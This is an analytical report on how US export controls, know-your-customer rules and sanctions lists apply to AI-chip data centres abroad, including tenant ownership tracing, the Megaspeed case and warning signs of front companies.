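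TPP measures the chips' speed, not how long a tenant keeps them. Renting 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds the threshold, but renting 700 for a year does not. With 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a tenant could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is around seven times the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and about a tenth of common estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. A tenant below the threshold could therefore train a substantial AI model, though not one of the largest.

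It is less clear whether the operator must count each tenant's use separately or add it together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each tenant. Morrison Foerster describes a data centre that provides more than the threshold to "companies", which suggests one total for all tenants from the listed countries. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each, only the second reading, which counts all 1,000 chips together, would require a licence. A careful operator would use the combined total until BIS clarifies the rule, because an operator that counts tenants separately could be breaking the law without realising it.

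The threshold can also apply across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If the American company links its halls in Riyadh and Frankfurt this way, 400 H100s rented to a Chinese tenant in each hall would together exceed the threshold. A zone's boundary doesn't affect the count, even if the zone is under German law and the rest of the building is under Saudi law. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves customers from the listed countries.

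A tenant could exploit the same definition by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators. None of the operators would exceed the threshold, and none could see what the others had rented out. The tenant would have 2,100 chips, although training a single model across them would be slow over ordinary internet connections.

### Recommender systems, licences and the February deadline

A tenant above the threshold may still be exempt if it uses the chips for a "commercial recommender system". These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS considers them less of a security threat, and Chinese retailers and video apps are major users of them.

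This exemption is hard for an IaaS provider to apply because it depends on what the tenant does with the chips. The same chips could rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. The provider could ask for a written declaration and look at patterns of network traffic and power use, but if the tenant encrypts its work, there is little else to inspect. Mixed uses are even harder to classify, such as the recommender systems that many companies now build from large language models.

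Without the exemption, the parties need a licence. BIS decides applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal, so having a Chinese parent company does not automatically rule out a licence. Before delivery, the company sending the chips needs the licence. If the use changes afterwards, the duty passes to the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder that took no part in the original sale, so an operator that bought its servers second-hand would also be covered.

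Data centres that were already providing this much computing to companies from the listed countries have 90 days to get a licence. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which is a strange penalty for something the regulations supposedly forbid. BIS may be threatening to withhold the next shipment because it is less sure that it can punish a service that began lawfully and has not changed. For an operator that replaces its chips every few years, losing access to new ones could be worse than a fine.

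### What "robust due diligence" involves

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers. They must find out whether anybody in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This inquiry is wider than the licence test. If a fund in Shanghai holds 15 per cent of the Malaysian firm, the operator should find this out, but a minority stake does not make the fund the firm's ultimate parent. The stake is a reason to check whether the fund appoints the firm's directors or owns more shares through another company.

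BIS's introduction prescribes no set of documents for all this, so operators have to design the check themselves. For the Malaysian firm, a reasonable one might go as follows:

1. Calculate the TPP of the chips the firm wants, and add whatever it already rents in linked halls.
2. Confirm where its head office is, with evidence beyond the register extract, such as the place where its managers work.
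3. Follow its ownership up to the ultimate parent and establish where that company has its headquarters.
4. Ask whether anybody else will use the computing power or benefit from it, and for what purpose.
5. Investigate anything that does not fit, such as a firm founded two months ago that can pay for 800 chips in advance.
6. Put a duty to report changes of ownership and use into the contract, and repeat the check while the rental lasts.

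The operator could probably run a lighter check on tenants far below the threshold, but it would still have to know enough about them to notice when several small accounts belong to one group. Latham & Watkins, writing before the rule existed, recommended monitoring customers' locations and IP addresses and keeping logs of who uses the service. Such logs would not reveal a tenant's parent company, and finding the parent through several layers of companies can take much more work than the rest of the check.

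The chip seller needs a licence if it knows about the intended use at the time of sale, so Nvidia or a server maker may also want the operator's list of large tenants, or at least a signed statement about them, before delivering. German or Saudi privacy law might restrict what the operator can share about its tenants with a supplier.

### Why the duty follows the chip

The duty to check tenants applies wherever the chip goes because American export law does. Normally, a foreign-made product is exempt if only a small share of it is controlled American parts. That "de minimis" exemption does not apply here, so a server assembled in Taiwan or Saudi Arabia is still subject to the rule if it contains a covered American chip. BIS also kept its older worldwide rule for advanced chips made abroad with American technology or software.

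The rule therefore covers all five operators considered for the Riyadh hall: the branch, the subsidiary, the joint venture, the reseller and the independent Saudi company. For the reseller, the duty may fall partly on the company that controls the chips. An operator could avoid the rule only by using chips outside American jurisdiction, such as Chinese chips that are free of American technology.

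Applying German law inside the hall would not change this, because Saudi Arabia can agree that Germany's rules replace some of its own, but neither country can release anyone from an American duty. German law could make that duty harder to carry out. If it prevented the operator from collecting the ownership papers it needed, the operator would have to refuse the tenant, keep the rental below the threshold or apply for a licence. The operator could not treat the missing papers as proof that the tenant had no Chinese parent.

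Even a private hub could come under the rule if the guest were a listed country. If China used one to house more than 760 H100s for its ministries, the supplier would very likely need a licence, because a Chinese ministry is an entity headquartered in China.

The operator's nationality matters more in another part of the rule. BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier files reports. In a zone in Malaysia, an American operator could therefore get chips more easily than a local competitor, but once the chips were running, both would have to check their tenants the same way. The Malaysian firm does not trigger the new licence requirement by renting in Riyadh, because the chips do not go to Malaysia.

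### Screening conditions in Gulf chip approvals

An operator in Riyadh may face a second American screening duty in the licence under which it received the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, including Country Group D:4, which contains Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS can attach conditions to each licence.

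In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Saudi company HUMAIN and the Emirati AI company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS sets KYC conditions case by case. Outsiders can't tell exactly what HUMAIN must ask its tenants, because the 2018 Act generally keeps licence information confidential. With its full allowance, HUMAIN could exceed the threshold by renting less than 1 per cent of the chips to Chinese customers, so a serious condition on tenants would make sense.

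In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced that they would jointly regulate access to a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and reserve its computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. This screening would limit who may run a service there, but each provider would still have to check its own tenants.

BIS has published a KYC condition for chips sold to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed case-by-case approval for some chips. The Compute Law Blog puts the ceiling at a TPP of 21,000, which would admit Nvidia's H200. The Federal Register text requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. The same wording could easily go into a Saudi licence, but it doesn't specify which documents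 to collect or how far up the chain of ownership to look.

In 2024 the Biden administration planned a more systematic scheme, under which BIS would approve whole data centres in advance. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), operators might have had to give detailed information about their customers, and the host country would have had to give assurances to the US government. The scheme would have suited a zone well, since the host state and the operator would both have made their commitments before the first tenant arrived. Gayed reports that the November rule removed the scheme, and welcomes the change as deregulation. Screening conditions will now depend more on individual licences, which are easier to adapt to each project but harder for other governments to examine or copy.

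### The dispute over earlier rentals

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave companies from the listed countries remote access. These assertions matter to operators with Chinese tenants because being found in breach of an existing rule is much more threatening than facing a new rule about future rentals.

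The disagreement is probably about the word "for" in BIS's existing requirement, which covers chips exported "for" a company headquartered in a listed country. Suppose that in 2024 a data centre company in Johor bought 5,000 chips because a Chinese company had promised to rent them all. The Johor company owned the chips and kept them in its own building. BIS could still argue that the supplier exported them for the Chinese company and so needed a licence at the time. The advisory opinions would be a weak defence, because they deal with providing computing power, not buying chips on a particular customer's behalf.

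The operator can reasonably reply that everyone involved seems to have understood that such rentals were legal. In July 2026 Freshfields still advised that US export controls did not generally prohibit them. Members of Congress who wanted to stop them described a gap in the law, and Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick's complaint that BIS had "no authority to require a license". BIS's May 2026 guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop their ongoing activities if they were otherwise complying with the regulations. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* also reported that data centres did not have to stop using the chips.

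The operator's argument seems stronger for a general cloud service that happened to have Chinese customers. BIS has a better case where a Chinese company ordered the project, chose the chips and took all the capacity, because the operator then looks like a buyer acting for someone else. A contract signed before the chips were ordered would be important evidence either way.

Morgan Lewis puts the current civil penalty at just under $375,000 per violation. Authorities have five years to bring a case, so they could still pursue a shipment from early 2024 until early 2029. Bills in Congress would extend that period to ten years and raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An operator that applies for a licence before the February deadline must also describe its existing service, which could give BIS evidence for a case over past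 conduct.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Section 744.24 depends on treating a rental as a use of the chip. A court might reject that reading, although the 2018 Act exempts most export rules from ordinary judicial review. The Remote Access Security Act would put the power to regulate rentals directly into the statute.

The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Representative Gabe Amo supported the bill but accused President Trump of loosening controls on chips for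 Saudi and Emirati data centres without strong safeguards.

McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields reported at the end of July 2026 that it was still awaiting a vote, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since. Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

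The Act would let BIS write rules for "remote access", but would not itself forbid any rental. The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk. These rules could apply to data centres inside the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover because a chip that stays in the country is never exported. They could also cover rentals below 12,000,000 TPP.

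The standard of care could become stricter too. The House definition includes access on a "negligent" basis, while section 744.24 requires knowledge. At present, an operator that carelessly fails to notice that a tenant has a Chinese parent company may escape liability if nothing it saw made that highly probable. Under rules based on the House text, carelessness could be enough for a civil penalty, though the bill leaves the standard for criminal cases unchanged. Operators would have more reason to check every tenant, even those that raise no suspicion.

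The Senate text is narrower, covering only access through IaaS by people and companies from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. IAPS objects that a company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the software tools as well as the machines, and recommends including those platforms. The House text seems to go further and cover finished software, which could let BIS control access to AI models themselves. For the hall in Riyadh, the Senate text with managed platforms added would probably be enough, because it would cover the large rentals that concern BIS without requiring an export check on everyone who uses a chatbot or a payroll program.

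## Tracing tenants who arrive through resellers and third countries

The Malaysian firm could pass an ordinary identity check with a genuine register extract, its founder's genuine passport and a real office in Kuala Lumpur, even if the people using the chips work for a company in Shenzhen. That company may own the firm through a chain of other companies, buy computing power that the firm resells, or log in to an account that the firm opened for it. All three arrangements are common in honest business.

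### How an operator can detect each arrangement

A subsidiary in a third country leaves the most records, because its share ownership has to be recorded. The operator can ask for a chart of the ownership up to the top company and check each link in the relevant country's company register. It can also check the chart against audited accounts, because the international accounting standard on related parties requires a company to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party. A firm that gives the operator a chart without a parent may have told its auditor something different. Morrison Foerster points out that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a top company in Hong Kong counts as a Chinese parent.

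An operator tracing a tenant's ownership often gets no further than a register that does not show shareholders to outsiders, as in the British Virgin Islands, or a nominee who holds shares for somebody else. European registers have also been harder to use since 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public. A cloud company may now have to show a legitimate interest before it can search one. For owners it cannot find in a register, the operator has only what the tenant chooses to supply. It should record the ultimate owner as unknown, because the last name it could find may belong to somebody acting for that owner.

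A reseller is harder to detect because everything in its file can be true. It signs the contract and pays the bills, and its owners may all be Malaysian. But its business can suggest that it is reselling. A firm with twelve employees and no product of its own has little use for 800 chips, and its website may openly offer them by the hour. The operator's contract can require resellers to disclose that they resell and to hand over the file on any end customer the operator picks. If the answers seem doubtful, the operator can have someone rent a few chips from the reseller and see what information it asks for.

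The file for a borrowed account describes the wrong company, so detection depends on what happens after the account opens. Payments may come from a company that isn't in the file, the administrators' email addresses may belong to another firm, or most of the work may happen while the Kuala Lumpur office is closed. Internet addresses are less useful because a user in Shenzhen can work remotely through a computer in Kuala Lumpur.

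The 2024 proposal would not help much with borrowed accounts, because the provider would verify the firm that signed the contract and its owners. The provider would not verify the company that logs in unless the signing firm counted as a reseller. The chip rule covers indirect access and would apply to that company if the rental were large enough.

### What US providers would have to demand of foreign resellers

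Under the 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an American provider would have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran customer identification programs like its own. This would give the provider four continuing tasks:

- notify the Commerce Department before supplying a new foreign reseller
- collect from each reseller, every year, the information needed to certify its program
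- file those certifications with the Department, together if it likes
- keep a copy of each reseller's written program and hand it over within ten calendar days of a request

The reseller keeps the files on ordinary customers, which are not part of the certification. The American provider would therefore know how a Saudi reseller checks its tenants without necessarily knowing who they are. Investigators would have to ask the reseller, in Saudi Arabia, for a name. The proposal makes it more likely that a file exists but does little to help investigators obtain it. A provider could close this gap by reserving a contractual right to see end-customer files, if local privacy law allows.

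The drafting is unclear on two points that matter for tracing. One clause requires resellers' programs to include periodic re-checks and a duty on customers to report new beneficial owners, but two others omit both when listing the parts of the program that resellers must follow. On the narrower reading, a reseller could verify a tenant once and never learn that a Chinese group had since bought it. The second point is the two-year minimum for keeping records, which mentions only US providers even though resellers must also have record-keeping procedures. The Department probably meant both rules to cover resellers, and a final rule could say so in a sentence.

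If a provider receives evidence that a reseller has no working program or makes no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, the provider must take steps to close the reseller's account and report any suspected attack. It must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of attacks. The Department's explanation is stricter and seems to start the 30 days when the provider receives the evidence. The regulation gives the reseller a chance to repair its program, which is sensible when the fault is a missing document, but an attacker renting through the reseller would have a month to move elsewhere.

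Resellers can also supply other resellers. The Department's explanation describes a foreign reseller as a company with an account at a US provider, which would exclude a second reseller that buys from the first. The regulation does not specify whose account it must be. If the second reseller falls outside the rule, anyone can avoid the check by adding another reseller to the chain.

For the chip rule, the operator in Riyadh would also need to know end customers' parent companies. It could ask each reseller for the name, ultimate parent and headquarters of every large end customer. Not asking for passports or home addresses would reduce the data collected and raise fewer privacy problems.

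The host state also has a reason to care about this, because a few careless resellers in one data hall could make chips harder to obtain throughout Saudi Arabia. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the American export-control system.

### Four ownership tests and one chain

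An operator that has traced a tenant's owners must still decide whether they matter, and American rules set four different tests for this. The 2024 proposal covers individuals who own at least 25 per cent of the tenant or have substantial control over it. The chip rule depends on where the tenant and its ultimate parent are headquartered, regardless of any lists they appear on. The other two tests each apply to a list of named companies and people, and to the companies they own.

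The older of these is the Treasury's 50 percent rule. Treasury keeps a list of blocked persons, with whom Americans generally may not deal. A company that isn't on the list is also blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Since 2014 Treasury has added together the stakes of all blocked owners, so two with 25 per cent each are enough. The rule counts only ownership, not control, so it doesn't cover a company in which a blocked person owns 40 per cent and appoints the whole board.

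The Commerce Department copied this approach in its Affiliates Rule, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods or technology to foreign companies on Commerce's main list, the Entity List. Before the rule, these restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's separate subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended them to any foreign company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List, on a second list of military end users, or on certain parts of the Treasury's list.

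The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade arrangement with China, though the suspension applies to affiliates in every country. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had linked an extension to talks on a broader deal with China, so another extension is quite possible.

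Until then the earlier position applies, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An unlisted subsidiary is not automatically restricted, but a supplier may not supply its listed parent through it. If the rule returns, so will a warning called Red Flag 29, under which a supplier that knows a listed party owns part of a customer would have to find out how much or, if it could not, get a licence before delivering. At present, uncertainty about ownership is a reason for caution but does not by itself stop a delivery.

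Suppose a company on the relevant list owns 60 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of the tenant. A Malaysian engineer owns the other half of the tenant. Multiplying the shares gives the company on the list 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 per cent, of the tenant.

Treasury checks at each link whether blocked persons own at least half, rather than multiplying the percentages along the chain. The listed company owns 60 per cent of A, so A is blocked. A owns 50 per cent of the tenant, so the tenant is blocked too. Kharon says that the arithmetic "resets" at each level, and that the Affiliates Rule works the same way.

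Resetting has some odd results. With three links of exactly 50 per cent, the listed company has an economic stake of only 12.5 per cent in the company at the bottom, yet that company is blocked. If the listed company owned all of A, and A owned 49 per cent of the tenant, the economic stake would be 49 per cent and the tenant would be free. The rule can also add direct and indirect stakes together. If A held 40 per cent of the tenant and the listed company held another 10 per cent directly, the total would be 50 per cent, because A's whole 40 per cent counts.

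The beneficial-owner test would put the engineer on file. It could not do the same for the listed company because it covers only individuals, but a man who owned the whole listed company would qualify through his indirect 30 per cent stake. The test would not forbid the rental in either case.

The headquarters test depends on more than ownership percentages. If the listed company's head office is in Dubai and it has no parent of its own, the chain does not lead to an arms-embargoed country. If its head office is in Shenzhen, the operator has to decide whether A is the tenant's parent. That is hard to decide when A holds half the shares, because neither A nor the engineer can outvote the other. The answer may depend on who appoints most of the directors or has a casting vote, so the operator should read the shareholders' agreement as well as the register. Whatever the operator concludes, the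 chip rule's due diligence requires it to find the Chinese stake.

| Test | Who counts | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Result for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owner, 2024 proposal | Individuals | 25 per cent, or substantial control | Proposed only | Engineer identified; listed company not named as an owner |
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Persons on Treasury's blocked list | 50 per cent in total, counted afresh at each link | In force | Tenant blocked |
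| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Companies on the Entity List and certain others | 50 per cent in total, counted afresh at each link | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | Not restricted automatically now; restricted if the rule returns |
| Headquarters, 2026 chip rule | The tenant and its ultimate parent | Location of headquarters, for rentals above the computing threshold | In force | Depends on where the listed company is based and whether A is the parent |

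An operator can use the same ownership chart for all four tests, provided it shows every stake the operator can find. A chart drawn only for the 2024 proposal might omit a 15 per cent shareholder whose stake, added to that of a 35 per cent shareholder, means the tenant is blocked. A company that knows the tests can also arrange its shares to avoid them, for example by reducing a 50 per cent stake to 49 per cent through a single sale, possibly to a friend.

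### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The main suspicion is that it helped move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China in breach of US rules, according to *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP in The Express Tribune. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of 11 November 2026, no charges against Megaspeed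 or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

On 23 November Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that licence applications to deal with them are likely to fail, and that the American and Singaporean investigations continue. Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that Commerce does not say in the listing that they have diverted any.

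*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. The article also reports that Nvidia undercounted by 50,000 the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-centre operators to check on the hardware, but two of them said they had none of it.

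These findings do not prove smuggling. The November chips could have come from a partner's stock or an order placed before June, and hardware missing from one building may be in another. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked other warehouses and found the missing equipment there, but it did not say how many chips it found. However, the November imports alone were almost 88 times the chip rule's threshold, which is equivalent to 200 GB300 chips.

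Searching the Entity List for Megaspeed's name would have found no match before 23 November 2026. By then Commerce had been investigating the company for about two years, and Nvidia had kept it on a private list for 17 months. Megaspeed would probably have passed an identity check too, since the company exists and its chief executive was a real person whom officials could interview.

It would have been more useful to ask who backed the company and who would use the chips. Thairath Online, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash without explaining where the money came from, and that US officials were looking into its ownership structure. A customer that cannot plausibly pay for what it buys may be buying for somebody else. The 2024 proposal would not have required anyone to ask about this. It requires the "means and source" of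 payment, but the examples it gives are card, account and wallet numbers, so Megaspeed could have supplied its own account number without revealing who had put the money there.

The listing also gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singaporean and Thai companies. 7Road is the name of a Chinese online-games company. The 2024 proposal would have helped here because it requires a business to disclose every name it has traded under, and a provider could have followed up on a former Chinese name. That would not have settled who owned Megaspeed afterwards, because companies can be sold.

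Commerce listed the seven companies individually, including Speedmatrix, which *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes as a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, a new company set up by Megaspeed would not be covered automatically. If it applied for an account in Riyadh, the operator would have to find the connection to Megaspeed on its own.

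An operator that rents out chips has an advantage over a company that sells them, because the chips stay in its racks and it can regularly check that none are missing. A tenant like Megaspeed could pass on access to the chips, but it could not ship them elsewhere.

### Whether identity checks work

The most relevant experiment involved firms that set up companies for clients, which is where somebody who wanted a front would start. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe how they posed as consultants who wanted a company and preferred confidentiality. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, the firms were expected to obtain proof of a client's identity.

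The researchers varied the emails at random so that differences in the replies would reflect the wording and not the kind of firm. In some, the consultant came from a low-corruption country such as Norway. Others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

In 48 per cent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity document. They were more cautious about the possible terrorist financiers but often ignored other obvious risks. Mentioning the rules or the penalties did not make firms more likely to ask for documents, and offering to pay extra made them much less likely to do so. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United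 States and Britain.

The 2024 proposal relies on providers to check riskier customers more carefully, which many of the company-formation firms did not do. But the tax havens had been under international pressure for years, and their better record suggests that checks improve when somebody enforces them. A zone where the Saudi authority tested its operators with false applications might do better than one where operators only filed yearly certificates.

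The experiment has limits as evidence about cloud companies. It measured whether firms asked for documents, but nobody sent any, so it could not test whether the firms would have spotted a forgery. The emails are also more than a decade old. Some company-formation firms sell secrecy, whereas a cloud company sells computing and gains little from a tenant's anonymity beyond the rent. The rent on several hundred AI chips is a lot of money, though, and the effect of the extra payment suggests that this matters. The operator also depends on company-formation firms directly. If one of them set up the Malaysian firm without asking who was behind it, the extract from the company register will be genuine but won't help the operator find out.

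Research on KYC checks for computing providers consists mostly of proposals. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early one in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require checks only above a threshold of computing power, which it would adjust over time, and to make providers keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that rental is easier to control than sale, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. This is a strong argument, but a provider will know to use these controls only if it finds out that something is wrong.

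*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can often tell what type of work a customer is running, such as training a large AI model, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's data. This could help with borrowed accounts. If a firm that claims to run a payroll service is training a large AI model, the operator has a reason to ask questions even if every document in the firm's file is genuine. The method does not identify who the work is for.

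Nobody seems to have repeated the *Global Shell Games* experiment with companies that rent out AI chips, although it would be cheap to do. Enforcement figures are a poor substitute. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration, but these charges don't cover rentals, and nobody knows how many cases investigators missed.

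A check that fails to stop a front company can still be useful afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the end user of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A signed statement about who will use the chips can support a charge like that, but a dishonest tenant doesn't have to make a false statement if the operator never asks for one.

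### Warning signs

Most tenants will not need a full investigation, so the operator needs a way to identify those that do. The signs below follow from the three arrangements and the Megaspeed case. Two of them, the small stakes and the shared addresses, also appear in Kharon's account of what BIS considers suspicious.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant orders far more chips than its own business could use | It resells, or fronts for another company | It is a start-up about to train its first model |
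| Its cash and revenue are tiny compared with the rental bill | Somebody else is paying | Investors have promised the money |
| A company outside the file makes the payments | Another company is using the account | A corporate group pays all its bills through one company |
| Logins or working hours do not fit the stated place of use | Another company is using the account | Staff work remotely |
| It shares an address or directors with a listed company | It is a subsidiary or front | A company-services firm uses one address for thousands of clients |
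| A listed or Chinese owner holds just under a threshold, such as 49 per cent | The owners arranged the shares to pass a test | Local law limits foreign ownership to 49 per cent |
| It once traded under another group's name | The old owner still controls it | The old owner really did sell it |
| It will not say who its end customers are | It is hiding a reseller's client | It has promised its clients confidentiality |

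Because honest tenants far outnumber front companies, most alerts will be false. In an invented example, an operator has 2,000 tenants, of which 10 are fronts, and one of these signs appears in 80 per cent of fronts and 10 per cent of honest firms. The operator would get alerts for 8 fronts and 199 honest firms, so about one alert in 26 would be right. If it turned away every tenant with the sign, it would lose a tenth of its honest tenants and still keep two fronts.

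Combining warning signs helps if they are independent. A new company with little cash and an enormous order shows three warning signs, but almost any AI start-up would show them too. Payments from an unknown company in Hong Kong would add more evidence, because being new does not explain them.

Front companies can also learn the signs. An owner can buy a ten-year-old company, route the payments through it and hire somebody in Kuala Lumpur to log in during office hours. Each step costs money and involves another person who might talk, but a customer that wants thousands of restricted chips can afford it. Money is harder to disguise because somebody has to pay the rent every month, so a tenant's bank statements and loan agreements may reveal more than its passports and register extracts.

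Automatic monitoring also creates a legal risk for the operator, because ignored facts can count as evidence of knowledge under export law. Somebody therefore needs to investigate each of the 207 alerts and record the outcome. A small operator may do better to monitor three warning signs and always follow them up than to monitor thirty and leave the alerts unread.

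## Screening against sanctions lists that conflict

Once the operator outside Riyadh knows who owns and runs the Malaysian firm, it has to compare their names with sanctions lists. Governments sanction different people and companies, so a tenant may appear on an American list and no other. Refusing such a tenant is usually safe, but it is sometimes illegal because another state forbids companies to act on the American list.

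### Which lists bind the operator

Most sanctions lists forbid dealing with the people on them. A company bound by such a list must freeze any property it holds that belongs to a listed person, and may not rent that person even a small web server. The US Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower. It restricts the supply of American goods, software and technology to the listed companies but does not forbid other business with them, such as buying their products.

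| List | What it restricts | How it could bind the operator |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Dealing | Through the law of the host, guest and home states, which must all apply it |
| US Treasury | Dealing | Directly, if the operator is an American company or its branch |
| US Commerce (Entity List) | Supply | Through American chips and software, whoever the operator is |
| European Union | Dealing | Directly, if the operator is an EU company or does the business partly in the EU; otherwise only through the treaty on the zone |
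| United Kingdom | Dealing | Directly, if the operator is a British company or acts in Britain |
| Saudi Arabia | Dealing | Through Saudi territory, unless the treaty sets the list aside |

UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter this duty prevails over any other treaty. Saudi Arabia and Germany therefore cannot agree to exempt the zone from the UN sanctions list.

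They could agree to leave out the Saudi list, which rests mainly on the kingdom's counter-terrorism law, but Saudi Arabia is unlikely to want that. For example, it has listed the Muslim Brotherhood as a terrorist organisation since 2014, and the EU has not. Even if German law allowed the group to rent a server in Riyadh, the Saudi government could try to stop it under its reserved power over harmful hosting.

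The EU list may not apply to every operator in a hall under German law. EU sanctions regulations apply within EU territory, to EU nationals and companies anywhere, and to business done at least partly in the EU. An American company renting out servers in Riyadh to a Malaysian firm may meet none of these conditions. If the treaty merely makes German law apply in the hall, the EU regulations keep those limits and do not cover an operator that meets none of them. The negotiators would have to add that every operator in the hall must follow the EU list.

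The lists also bind individual employees. A British sales manager in Riyadh has to obey the UK list, a German colleague the EU list, and an American engineer the Treasury list, even if a Saudi subsidiary employs all three. The subsidiary may have to keep some of them from working with a tenant that it is free to serve.

The Entity List is the hardest sanctions list to apply to a rental. If Megaspeed, which is now on it, rented fifty chips in Riyadh, the operator could rely on the old advisory opinions that providing computing power is not an export. But Commerce could argue that a listed tenant is a user of the chips, as large Chinese tenants are under the 2026 chip rule, and that the operator needs a licence. An operator should get an answer from Commerce on whether it needs one before accepting such a tenant.

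Arnold & Porter point out that the duties in the 2024 proposal would apply in addition to existing sanctions and export controls.

### Stricter lists, contradictory orders and blocking laws

If one state lists a tenant and the others take no position, the operator can satisfy all of them by refusing the tenant. No known Saudi rule obliges a cloud company to accept every applicant. But refusing anyone who appears on any list would give every government that publishes one a veto over the operator's tenants.

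Refusing to serve a listed customer does not help if one state forbids the service and another requires it. Under the EU's Data Act, a cloud provider must give customers in the EU at least 30 days to retrieve their data after a contract ends. If the United States adds one of those customers to a sanctions list, an American provider needs a Treasury licence to keep serving it, even for those 30 days. Without a licence, the provider has to break either US sanctions law or the Data Act.

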